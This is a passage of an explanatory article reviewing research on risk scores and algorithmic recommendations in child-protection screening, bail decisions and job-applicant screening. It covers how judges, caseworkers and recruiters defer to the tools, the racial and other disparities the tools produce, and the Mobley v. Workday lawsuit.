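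The developers respond by checking the scores against data the agency does not control. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) compares removal scores with hospital records of children's injuries. Cheng and colleagues cite later work that found children with higher scores in the tool's second version had more hospital visits for injuries. In Colorado, higher scores were also associated with more harm in the hospital data, and the pattern was similar across the main racial, sex and income groups.

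This is good evidence that the scores carry information about danger. It does not show that removal is the best outcome to predict, because hospital records capture broken bones better than hunger or being left alone for days. As with the Austrian job scores, a prediction of a bad outcome does not show how much an intervention would help.

### Records that a family cannot shed

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, published an audit of the Allegheny tool in 2023. Its researchers objected that some inputs can mark a family indefinitely, because a parent cannot undo having been in the county jail or having used the county's public mental health services. NCCPR made a similar point when it called the scores "scarlet numbers".

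Earlier reports can also raise a family's later scores. One screener described a family that the agency had just investigated and found to be caring well for its children. An anonymous caller then repeated the allegation, and the tool again rated the family as high risk. Screeners also told Cheng and colleagues of separated parents who report each other in retaliation. If each report adds to the record, a malicious caller can make the next investigation more likely, much as past refusals could affect later visa ratings in Britain.

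In the tool's defence, screeners could see nearly all of these records before it existed, and the county expected them to look. The tool uses the records consistently, whereas a hurried screener might read one family's history and skip another's. The supervisor can set aside a history that no longer matters. But a screener cannot tell from a score of 19 how much of it comes from a jail sentence that, according to the file, ended 12 years ago. The county could reduce this problem by giving old records less weight or removing them after some years, and could test how much accuracy the score would lose.

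### Poverty and disability

Families who rely on public services leave more records than families who pay privately. For example, the county's data include therapy provided through a public programme but not therapy a parent pays for privately. Nine of the 13 workers Cheng and colleagues interviewed said the tool scored families too high or too low for this reason. This can also affect parents with disabilities, particularly psychiatric ones, because the first version of the tool used records of public mental health care. The ACLU's researchers warned that such a tool could penalise parents for seeking treatment or for having a disability.

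The county replied that for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score, compared with similar families without benefits. It also stopped using benefits as an input in the second version, from November 2018. But one supervisor pointed out that other records may be more common among poor families and raise their scores anyway. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's review, one study found that after scoring began, poor families faced more investigation in some counties, while disparities fell in others.

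The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial left out disability as well as race and ethnicity. When it scored one child whom a court later removed and one whom the court did not, it gave the removed child the higher risk 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the Allegheny tool. A county can therefore build a tool of similar accuracy without disability records, which weakens the case for including them. This does not prove that the records are useless for prediction, because the developers had far more cases to learn from in Colorado.

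Oregon's human services department stopped using a screening algorithm after concerns that it might disproportionately affect Black families, and California's social services department abandoned plans for a tool partly because of worries about racial equity. Stopping a tool does not remove the disparities in decisions people make without one, and in Allegheny County those disparities existed before the county began using scores.

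## Bail decisions made with a risk score on the desk

Allegheny County introduced a score and a default at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much effect each had. Kentucky's courts allow a cleaner comparison because judges there already heard a risk level for each defendant before June 2011, when the state attached a recommendation to most of the levels without changing the scoring.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant until trial without payment or set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and protect the public. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at 7,500 dollars. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

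A pretrial score usually estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. A new arrest is used as a proxy for a new crime, but it also depends on where police look for crime.

### Twelve questions and a phone call

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky scored defendants with one version of a points rule that had 12 yes/no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. A previous misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and a missed court date in an earlier criminal case added 2 points each. A defendant with all four scored 13, the top of the moderate range (6 to 13). Lacking a verified means of support added 1 point, which would move that defendant to 14 and into the high-risk group.

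A court officer interviewed the defendant in jail, worked out the score and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The officer told the judge the level (low, moderate or high) but not the points, so the judge could not tell a 6 from a 13. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

The June 2011 law recommended release without money bail for every low-risk and moderate-risk defendant and made no recommendation for the rest. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

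About 90 per cent of cases fell below the new threshold of 14 points, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent of cases. A threshold of 4 would have matched their existing practice. The legislature could have set either threshold using the same scores, and by choosing 14 it asked judges to be far more lenient than they had been.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

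Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from this period. The simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, because the law recommended nothing for them. Relative to that group, the rate of lenient decisions (release without money bail) for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points, or about half of its initial level of 31 per cent.

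The second comparison looks only at defendants close to the threshold. Before the law, those just below it were already 6.5 points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above. The judge heard "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had earlier felony convictions. After the law the gap was 12.7 points. The label and the felony records differed in both periods, so subtracting one gap from the other removes their effect:

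12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 points

Only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points got a lenient decision, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

There is a complication. The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides and only the label changed. The jump in lenient decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9/9.9). The label's effect at the upper threshold could be at most 8.1 points. If a fifth of that was new, the recommendation's own effect was

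6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 = 4.6 points

The recommendation therefore raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent, for defendants near the threshold.

Another check looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see without software that these people were low risk, yet the rate of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 per cent.

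The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law, so the earlier gap of 6.5 points is imprecise. The recommendation also came from a statute, and judges may defer more to their legislature than to a software company, so a recommendation without a law behind it might have a smaller effect.

### The recommendation as cover

Most judges already knew the risk level, so the information in the recommendation should have changed their decisions hardly at all. Albright proposes that the recommendation mattered because it made a mistake less damaging to the judge. A judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can show that a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. If the judge followed an official recommendation, some of the blame moves to whoever wrote it.

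In Albright's model a judge compares two expected costs to their own reputation:

cost of a lenient decision = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × blame for jailing

Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20 per cent and the judge would receive 10 units of blame for it. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and the judge would then receive 3 units of blame. The expected blame is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for release without money bail and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame for misconduct to 6 units, the expected blame for release falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the risk of misconduct is still 20 per cent.

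Some remarks from court fit the idea that officials can use a risk score to defend their decisions. At a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted 300 dollars in cash from a man with three pending cases. The presiding official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with" the risk assessment, so the man was released without payment. Officials can also be criticized when their decisions don't match the score. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over a low bail for a man who went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment.

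The Kentucky data cannot show why judges followed the recommendation. The data suggest that it did more than inform them, but Albright claims only that the results are consistent with a change in incentives. Judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was quicker than giving a reason.

Recommendations have influenced decisions in other settings too. Albright cites a study of American immigration detention in which releases fell by half after the software stopped recommending release, although its predictions changed at the same time. In an older study of sentencing guidelines, officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and their errors still affected the sentences judges imposed.

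### Equal scores and a wider racial gap

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with the same Kentucky score had similar chances of a lenient decision, but afterwards white defendants had a better chance. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The main text of the 2025 version omits these results.

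Most of the racial difference came from variation between judges. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants had responded less to the recommendation, for defendants of either race.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One county has 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and its judges raise lenient decisions by 20 points for everyone. Another has 500 of each, and its judges raise them by 5 points for everyone. Across both counties, the average gain is

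white defendants: (950 × 20 + 500 × 5) / 1,450 = 14.8 points

Black defendants: (50 × 20 + 500 × 5) / 550 = 6.4 points

No judge in the example treats anyone differently because of race, but the statewide gap grows by more than 8 points.

Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties expected the recommendation to protect them less from blame. This explanation is speculative. More Black defendants live in Kentucky's urban counties, and the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural. Whatever the reason, a uniform recommendation led to a disparity between people with equal scores because judges could decide how far to follow it.

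### Measuring whether an override was right

Whether judges should follow a recommendation depends on what they know beyond the data the software uses. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. Each judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and the details of the charge. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

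The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. An override does not necessarily mean that the judge disputed the prediction, since a lenient judge may agree that a defendant is riskier than most and still think the risk acceptable. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 per cent with the lowest scores had been released instead.

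Court records don't directly show how much misconduct there would have been under the algorithm's decisions, because it would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within a shift. Differences between judges' results therefore reflect the judges more than their defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants and 12 per cent of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90 per cent and 13 per cent do. A line through these points reaches 14 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent, where every outcome would be known. Repeating this for different score thresholds, with all 62 judges, gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate.

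The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8 per cent for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, just over 80 per cent of the total. For all defendants it was 14.7 per cent, which is also the rate a judge would get by choosing at random. A judge who released 80 per cent and had a misconduct rate of 16 per cent would thus have done worse than both the algorithm and random selection.

By this measure 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than random selection. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. The 69 per cent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90 per cent figure is more certain and hardly changes when Angelova and colleagues weight offences by social cost or count only some kinds of misconduct.

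In these results, the algorithm did little better than chance, with an estimated advantage of less than one percentage point at a release rate of about 80 per cent. The court's choice of whom to jail looks at least as poor. For every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom roughly 132 (16 per cent) committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147 cases, so the 170 people jailed would have added only about 15, a rate of 9 per cent. The margin of error is wide enough that the true rate for the jailed group could be about 20 per cent, so they may not have been the safer group, but there is little sign that they were much more dangerous.

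### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar risk scores. Judges' experience, sex, race and political party did not predict whether they were in the better group, nor did having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

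The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a witness. They set money bail more often. After another defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct. The stronger judges more often released people on conditions such as addiction treatment or counselling. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

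The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller unwarranted racial gaps in release. This counts against the idea that the less accurate judges gave up accuracy to reduce racial disparities. In Allegheny County, by contrast, child-protection workers as a group narrowed the racial gap when they departed from the tool. Those workers could read a family's records and a caller's account, while a bail judge had a short report and a few minutes to decide.

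To act on these findings, an agency would first have to identify its good judges, and most of the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for that. Forbidding overrides would raise average accuracy in this city but would also stop the best judges from improving on the algorithm.

Public pressure does not make judges better at choosing when to override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. This pattern would be expected if judges follow recommendations partly to avoid blame, since releasing someone against the software's advice is most dangerous to a judge's career just before an election.

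### A simulation in which software decides

Much of the enthusiasm for pretrial scores comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a program on past New York City cases and estimated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. The program could have reduced crime by about 25 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have achieved such gains while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people among those in jail.

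Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem of missing outcomes and also relied on differences between strict and lenient judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had the program choose additional defendants to jail from that group until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. They also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges treat noise as signal.

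But every gain in the simulation depends on jailing the people the program ranks as riskiest and releasing the rest. In court the judge makes the final decision, and the mid-Atlantic judges departed from their software in 18 per cent of cases, mostly for the worse. The simulation also fixes in advance either how many people go to jail or how much crime there is. Since real courts fix neither, judges may use a new score to detain more people, fewer people or different people.

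### What happened when courts adopted scores

Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the same Kentucky law as Albright and found much smaller benefits than the simulation predicted. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes increased somewhat. According to Albright, Stevenson also found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient, and that the change in racial disparities disappeared once she allowed for different trends in different courts.

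Albright found a large effect on bail decisions, and Stevenson found a small one on whether defendants were in jail. Both can be true because a lenient decision doesn't always change that. Some defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway, so leniency only saves them money. Others stay in jail because of another case or an immigration hold.

A more favourable report concerns Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2014. This widely used tool scores defendants on their age and criminal history. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* cites a study of more than 60,000 people by the research organisation MDRC. The study found less money bail, more releases without payment and no rise in missed court dates or new crime. Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development. The county also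 trained its judges and changed other policies at the same time, so the tool may not account for all of these results.

Randomised trials avoid that difficulty. In Dane County's trial, the court received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for half of the eligible defendants over two and a half years, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). A formula turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a written promise. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data and found little overall effect on decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. It also found hints that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

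Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of these data to ask whether the decisions had become more accurate. They counted two errors: cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, and a signature bond for someone who did not behave well. The first kind is invisible, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the two halves of the trial anyway:

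errors = all who would behave well − those released who did + those released who did not

The number of defendants who would behave well if released is unknown, but it should be the same in both halves, so it cancels out when one half's errors are subtracted from the other's. Suppose that without the tool, 70 of 100 defendants are released, of whom 56 behave well and 14 do not, and that with the tool, 74 are released, of whom 60 behave well and 14 do not. If K of the 100 would behave well, there are (K − 56) + 14 = K − 42 errors without the tool and (K − 60) + 14 = K − 46 with it, so the tool prevents four errors whatever K is.

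Ben-Michael and colleagues detected no improvement in the accuracy of bail decisions when the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) was available in the trial. Decisions agreed with its recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases with the PSA and 69.9 per cent without it. Following the tool automatically would have been worse than human decisions made with or without it, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

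Angelova and colleagues' finding that an algorithm beats 90 per cent of judges does not necessarily contradict this, because they held the release rate fixed and so tested only how well the software ranked defendants. The Wisconsin comparison also tested the threshold, and the PSA's recommendations were stricter than the judge's own decisions. As in the test of language models on emergency patients, good ranking did not guarantee a good threshold.

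The newest trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges decide from a paper file without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first arrests. Here the judges were much stricter than the tool. These are the shares of all cases in each half of the trial in which the PSA recommended release without cash bail:

| Judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
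|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Set cash bail anyway | 52.7% | 46.1% |

Among defendants the tool recommended releasing, judges released 20 per cent (13.3/66.0) without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 28 per cent (18.0/64.1) when they did. This relative increase of about 40 per cent is close to Albright's estimate for Kentucky. When the tool did not recommend release, judges released about 15 per cent of defendants in both halves. The Utah judges received the score and the recommendation together, so the trial can't separate their effects, but it is further evidence that a recommendation to release can make strict judges more lenient. Even with the PSA, they set cash bail for most of the people it recommended releasing.

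Imai and colleagues also object that pretrial scores, like the Austrian job scores, estimate the risk without an intervention rather than how much the intervention would change it. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and some would be arrested again either way. Bail stops others from committing a crime, and it may make some people more likely to offend. A judge who sees only a high score cannot tell which of these groups the defendant belongs to.

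## Job applicants ranked before a recruiter looks

A bail judge decides every defendant's case, if only in a few minutes, but a recruiter may never open some applications. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large American company that received about 200 applications for each opening in fields such as consulting and data science. Its recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants after seeing only their résumés. That left about ten to interview, and the company hired roughly one of them.

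Recruiters used to do the first screening of job applicants themselves, but many employers now leave part of it to software. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 94 per cent used automated tools to filter or rank candidates.

### From application to interview

| Step | What software may do | How an applicant can drop out unseen |
|---|---|---|
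| Advert | A job site recommends candidates to the employer | The recruiter looks only at recommended people |
| Application form | A filter checks stated requirements, such as a degree | The filter rejects the application |
| Résumé | A program scores and ranks applicants | The recruiter stops before reaching them |
| Test or first interview | Software asks the questions or marks the answers | They fall below a pass mark or don't finish |
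| Final interviews and offer | Software rarely decides | Rarely |

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. The share of companies where nobody looks at some applications is probably higher, because a recruiter can open only the top-ranked profiles and reject the rest with one click, and the recruiter has still formally made every decision.

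Ranking applicants can save recruiters little time. In one study of hiring for software jobs, recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At that pace, a recruiter could glance at all 200 applications for an ordinary opening in about an hour and three quarters. Ranking saves far more time when thousands of people apply.

An extra step can also reduce the number of applicants without rejecting anyone. In an experiment described in *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), all 4,323 applicants for four jobs were invited to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. An employer that considered only those who finished would lose about three quarters of its applicants, including some who couldn't spare the time.

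### How the software scores an application

After any filter, a program may compare the text of the résumé with the text of the advert. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the vector for the advert and b is the vector for the résumé, and a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The score measures how similar the texts are, which is only loosely related to how well the applicant would do the job.

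Other programs learn from past applicants, and their rankings depend heavily on what they are trained to predict. Li and colleagues describe some vendors that predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview, and others that predict hiring but count everyone who never got an interview as a failure. Both methods treat recruiters' past rejections as correct. Li and colleagues trained their own models only on applicants who had been interviewed, so that the models would learn from the results of those interviews.

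Some newer tools use a language model to score applications against a list of criteria, such as experience managing a team. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, report that working systems add these models to older keyword searches and filters without replacing them. So even if a language model can interpret unusual careers well, a filter may remove those applications before the model receives them. Some recent tools also search the web for candidates and choose their own next steps. None of the 40 works in Zhao and Wei's main sample tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

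### People whom recruiters had turned down

The best evidence that scoring can widen access comes from a field experiment in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020). A large company trained a model on past applications for software engineering jobs to predict who would receive an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. A random half of these 800 got an interview automatically, while the rest went through the usual human screening. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

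Human screeners gave interviews to about 50 per cent of the people the model had picked. The automatic rule raised this to about 80 per cent, and the others had mostly withdrawn. The difference of 30 points consists of people whom the software chose and recruiters would have turned down. Their success rate is

extra offers / extra interviews

With 400 people in each half, the rule produced about 120 extra interviews. About 37 per cent of the extra candidates passed, which means roughly 44 extra offers. The extra candidates were 14 per cent more likely to pass than those both the software and the recruiters had chosen, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they wrote more code. Many lacked a referral, previous experience or a degree from an elite college. The software also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities.

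Cowgill argues that a model trained on recruiters' choices could correct their bias because the recruiters were inconsistent. They usually turned down people from little-known colleges but occasionally let one through, perhaps because a different screener had the file that day. Those people did well in interviews, and the model learned from them. If the recruiters had been perfectly consistent, the model would have had no such examples and would have copied their bias.

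Cowgill also shows why a model's weights don't reliably indicate who benefits from it. A model may subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters had been penalising them more heavily. Similarly, the Austrian job-seeker model subtracts points for being a woman, but that doesn't show whether women would have fared better with advisers alone.

However, this experiment only added interviews. Applicants the model did not pick still went to a human screener, so the results provide little evidence about a system in which a low score ends the application. They also come from a draft paper about one type of job at one company.

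### A bonus for applicants the model knows little about

Relying on recruiters' inconsistency is a haphazard way to learn about unusual candidates. Li and colleagues tested a deliberate method on 88,666 past applications. They trained two models on data from 2016 and 2017 and had them choose whom to interview from January 2018 to April 2019. The standard model picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other model added an exploration bonus:

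score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greater for people whose combination of education, work history and other features is rare in the data. An invented example shows the effect. The model gives a typical applicant a 20 per cent chance with an uncertainty of 2 points, and a theatre graduate a 15 per cent chance with an uncertainty of 8. Their scores are

typical applicant: 20 + 1.96 × 2 = 23.9

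theatre graduate: 15 + 1.96 × 8 = 30.7

The theatre graduate gets the interview. The bonus gives a group a chance to prove itself, and it shrinks as the company interviews more of the group's members. After more interviews with theatre graduates, the uncertainty might fall to 3 points and the bonus to 5.9. If the estimate for them is now 22 per cent, they score 27.9 and keep getting interviews. If it is 12 per cent, they score 17.9 and fall behind.

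| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. Both models chose people whom the company was far more likely to hire than those recruiters chose. The standard model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the other, which added a bonus for any unusual profile rather than race as such, more than doubled it. A version of the bonus model without data on race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black and Hispanic people than recruiters did. At least in the short run, the bonus model led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model.

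No company used these models to choose real interviewees, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done, mainly from similar applicants who were. This would make the models look better than they are if recruiters had rejected people for weaknesses that the data didn't show. But the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and strict screeners chose no better people than lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had little insight beyond the data. Success was measured by whether the company hired someone, so any bias among its interviewers affects that measure.

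### Software as the interviewer

Software can also gather the information a recruiter uses to decide. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

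Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73 per cent received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17 per cent more likely to get a job and stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted worse results. In a survey, 3.3 per cent of applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview and 6.0 per cent after a human one. When applicants had a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. However, 5 per cent of those assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7 per cent of the AI interviews had technical problems.

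The AI covered slightly more of the required topics. In a later version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute much of the AI's advantage to consistency and report no loss of productivity among the people hired. But recruiters judged their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, so some of the difference may come from how they graded. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

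Two other field experiments had similar results. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery and colleagues (2024) found that AI assessment narrowed the gap between men's and women's application completion rates. Showing the AI's scores to human evaluators also closed a gap in their ratings that had disadvantaged women. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), an AI tool that assessed interviews predicted applicants' later success in the job market substantially better than recruiters did.

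### Names on equal résumés

A tool can also introduce its own bias. An Amazon program penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's crew team. Language models can do something similar without training on one company's hiring history, because they have already learned associations from large amounts of text.

Researchers usually test for discrimination by changing the name on a résumé and keeping the qualifications the same. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised test in which leading language models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports that tools in another test favoured names that sounded white or male. Because the two tests found opposite gender preferences, an employer can't assume a result for one model applies to the product it has bought.

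Wilson and colleagues tested three embedding models for racial bias by having them rank invented résumés. White candidates made up between 61 and 84 per cent of the top tenth, depending on the type of job and whether the other candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without bias, the figure would be about half. When résumés are nearly equal, a tiny difference in score can decide the order, so these figures don't show how much better qualified a Black candidate would have to be to overtake a white one. The models are also small and date from before 2025.

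### What people do with a recommendation

Employers often rely on the recruiter to catch such bias, but the software's suggestions strongly influence recruiters. Cowgill's screeners agreed with the model's choice of candidate in 85 per cent of cases when they knew the model had made it, compared with only 60 per cent among screeners who did not know.

Deferring to the model was sensible in that company, since the screeners' ratings did not improve its prediction of who would pass the interview. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found something similar at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who overruled the test results more often ended up with worse hires. An earlier version of the paper reports that testing lengthened the time new workers stayed by about 15 per cent. The study compares managers rather than single decisions, so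 some of their exceptions may have been right.

Wilson and colleagues tested what happens when the advice is biased. They gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who rejected the fifth had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

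For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations shown | White candidates got two of the three places |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| Biased towards white candidates, as in the real models | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 9% |

People treated the groups equally without biased advice, but copied the bias almost exactly when given it in the realistic case. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

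The 90 per cent figure is the share of decisions in which white candidates got the larger number of places, and even then one place went to someone from the other group. Because the candidates were about equally good, participants lost nothing by following the software. The experiment shows that a recommendation can settle a close choice, but not that people would pass over a clearly better candidate. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, refers to recruiters, but the participants were members of the public who took part online for pay. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

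Wilson and colleagues also tested a countermeasure by having some participants first take an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links race with social status. This appeared to increase choices that went against racial stereotypes by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants went against the stereotype of Asian candidates by choosing them less often for low-paid jobs, which did not help those candidates.

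An employer that wants the recruiter's opinion as an independent check on the software could ask for it before showing the recommendation. Cowgill's comparison suggests that the recruiter would then disagree with the software much more often. Whether this improves hiring depends on whether the recruiter or the software is right more often, which the employer would have to test with interviews.

### The same rejection at every employer

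Applicants turned down by a biased recruiter can try another company, but a biased scoring tool can affect them at every company that uses it. Li and colleagues cite a report that 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies work with the same hiring vendor, HireVue. Job sites also rank applicants for small employers that never chose to buy a screening tool.

Imagine someone who applies to 100 employers, each of which interviews 5 per cent of its applicants. If the employers judge independently and the applicant has an average chance at each, the probability that all of them say no is

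0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. If all 100 use the same score and the same threshold, the first rejection settles the other 99, and the probability is 95 per cent. Applicants receive five interviews on average in both cases. With independent employers, nearly everyone gets at least one, whereas with the shared score 5 per cent of people get 100 interviews each and everyone else gets none.

Real labour markets lie somewhere between these extremes. Employers with the same vendor may set different requirements or use different models, and human recruiters can also share prejudices. But a shared tool spreads mistakes more widely and makes them harder to discover. When employers judge differently, one may hire a person the others rejected and find out that the others were wrong. If they all reject the same people, none of them gets that evidence, and the vendor can't use it to correct its model.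 An exploration bonus could restore some of the variety in employers' decisions.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) reports that he had submitted more than 100 applications to companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time.

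Workday denies this and argues that its customers make the decisions. It told HR Dive (2026) that its products help employers handle growing numbers of applicants "with a focus on human decision-making". It also said it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. Other details can still put a group at a disadvantage, as with Amsterdam's welfare model. The plaintiffs point to career breaks and medical leave, which can be signs of illness.

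The federal court in California dismissed the complaint, but Mobley amended it. The court then held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible that customers had delegated the task of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had supported this argument.

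In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim in a nationwide collective action. Mobley had to meet only a low standard of proof at this stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that he met it by alleging a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join.

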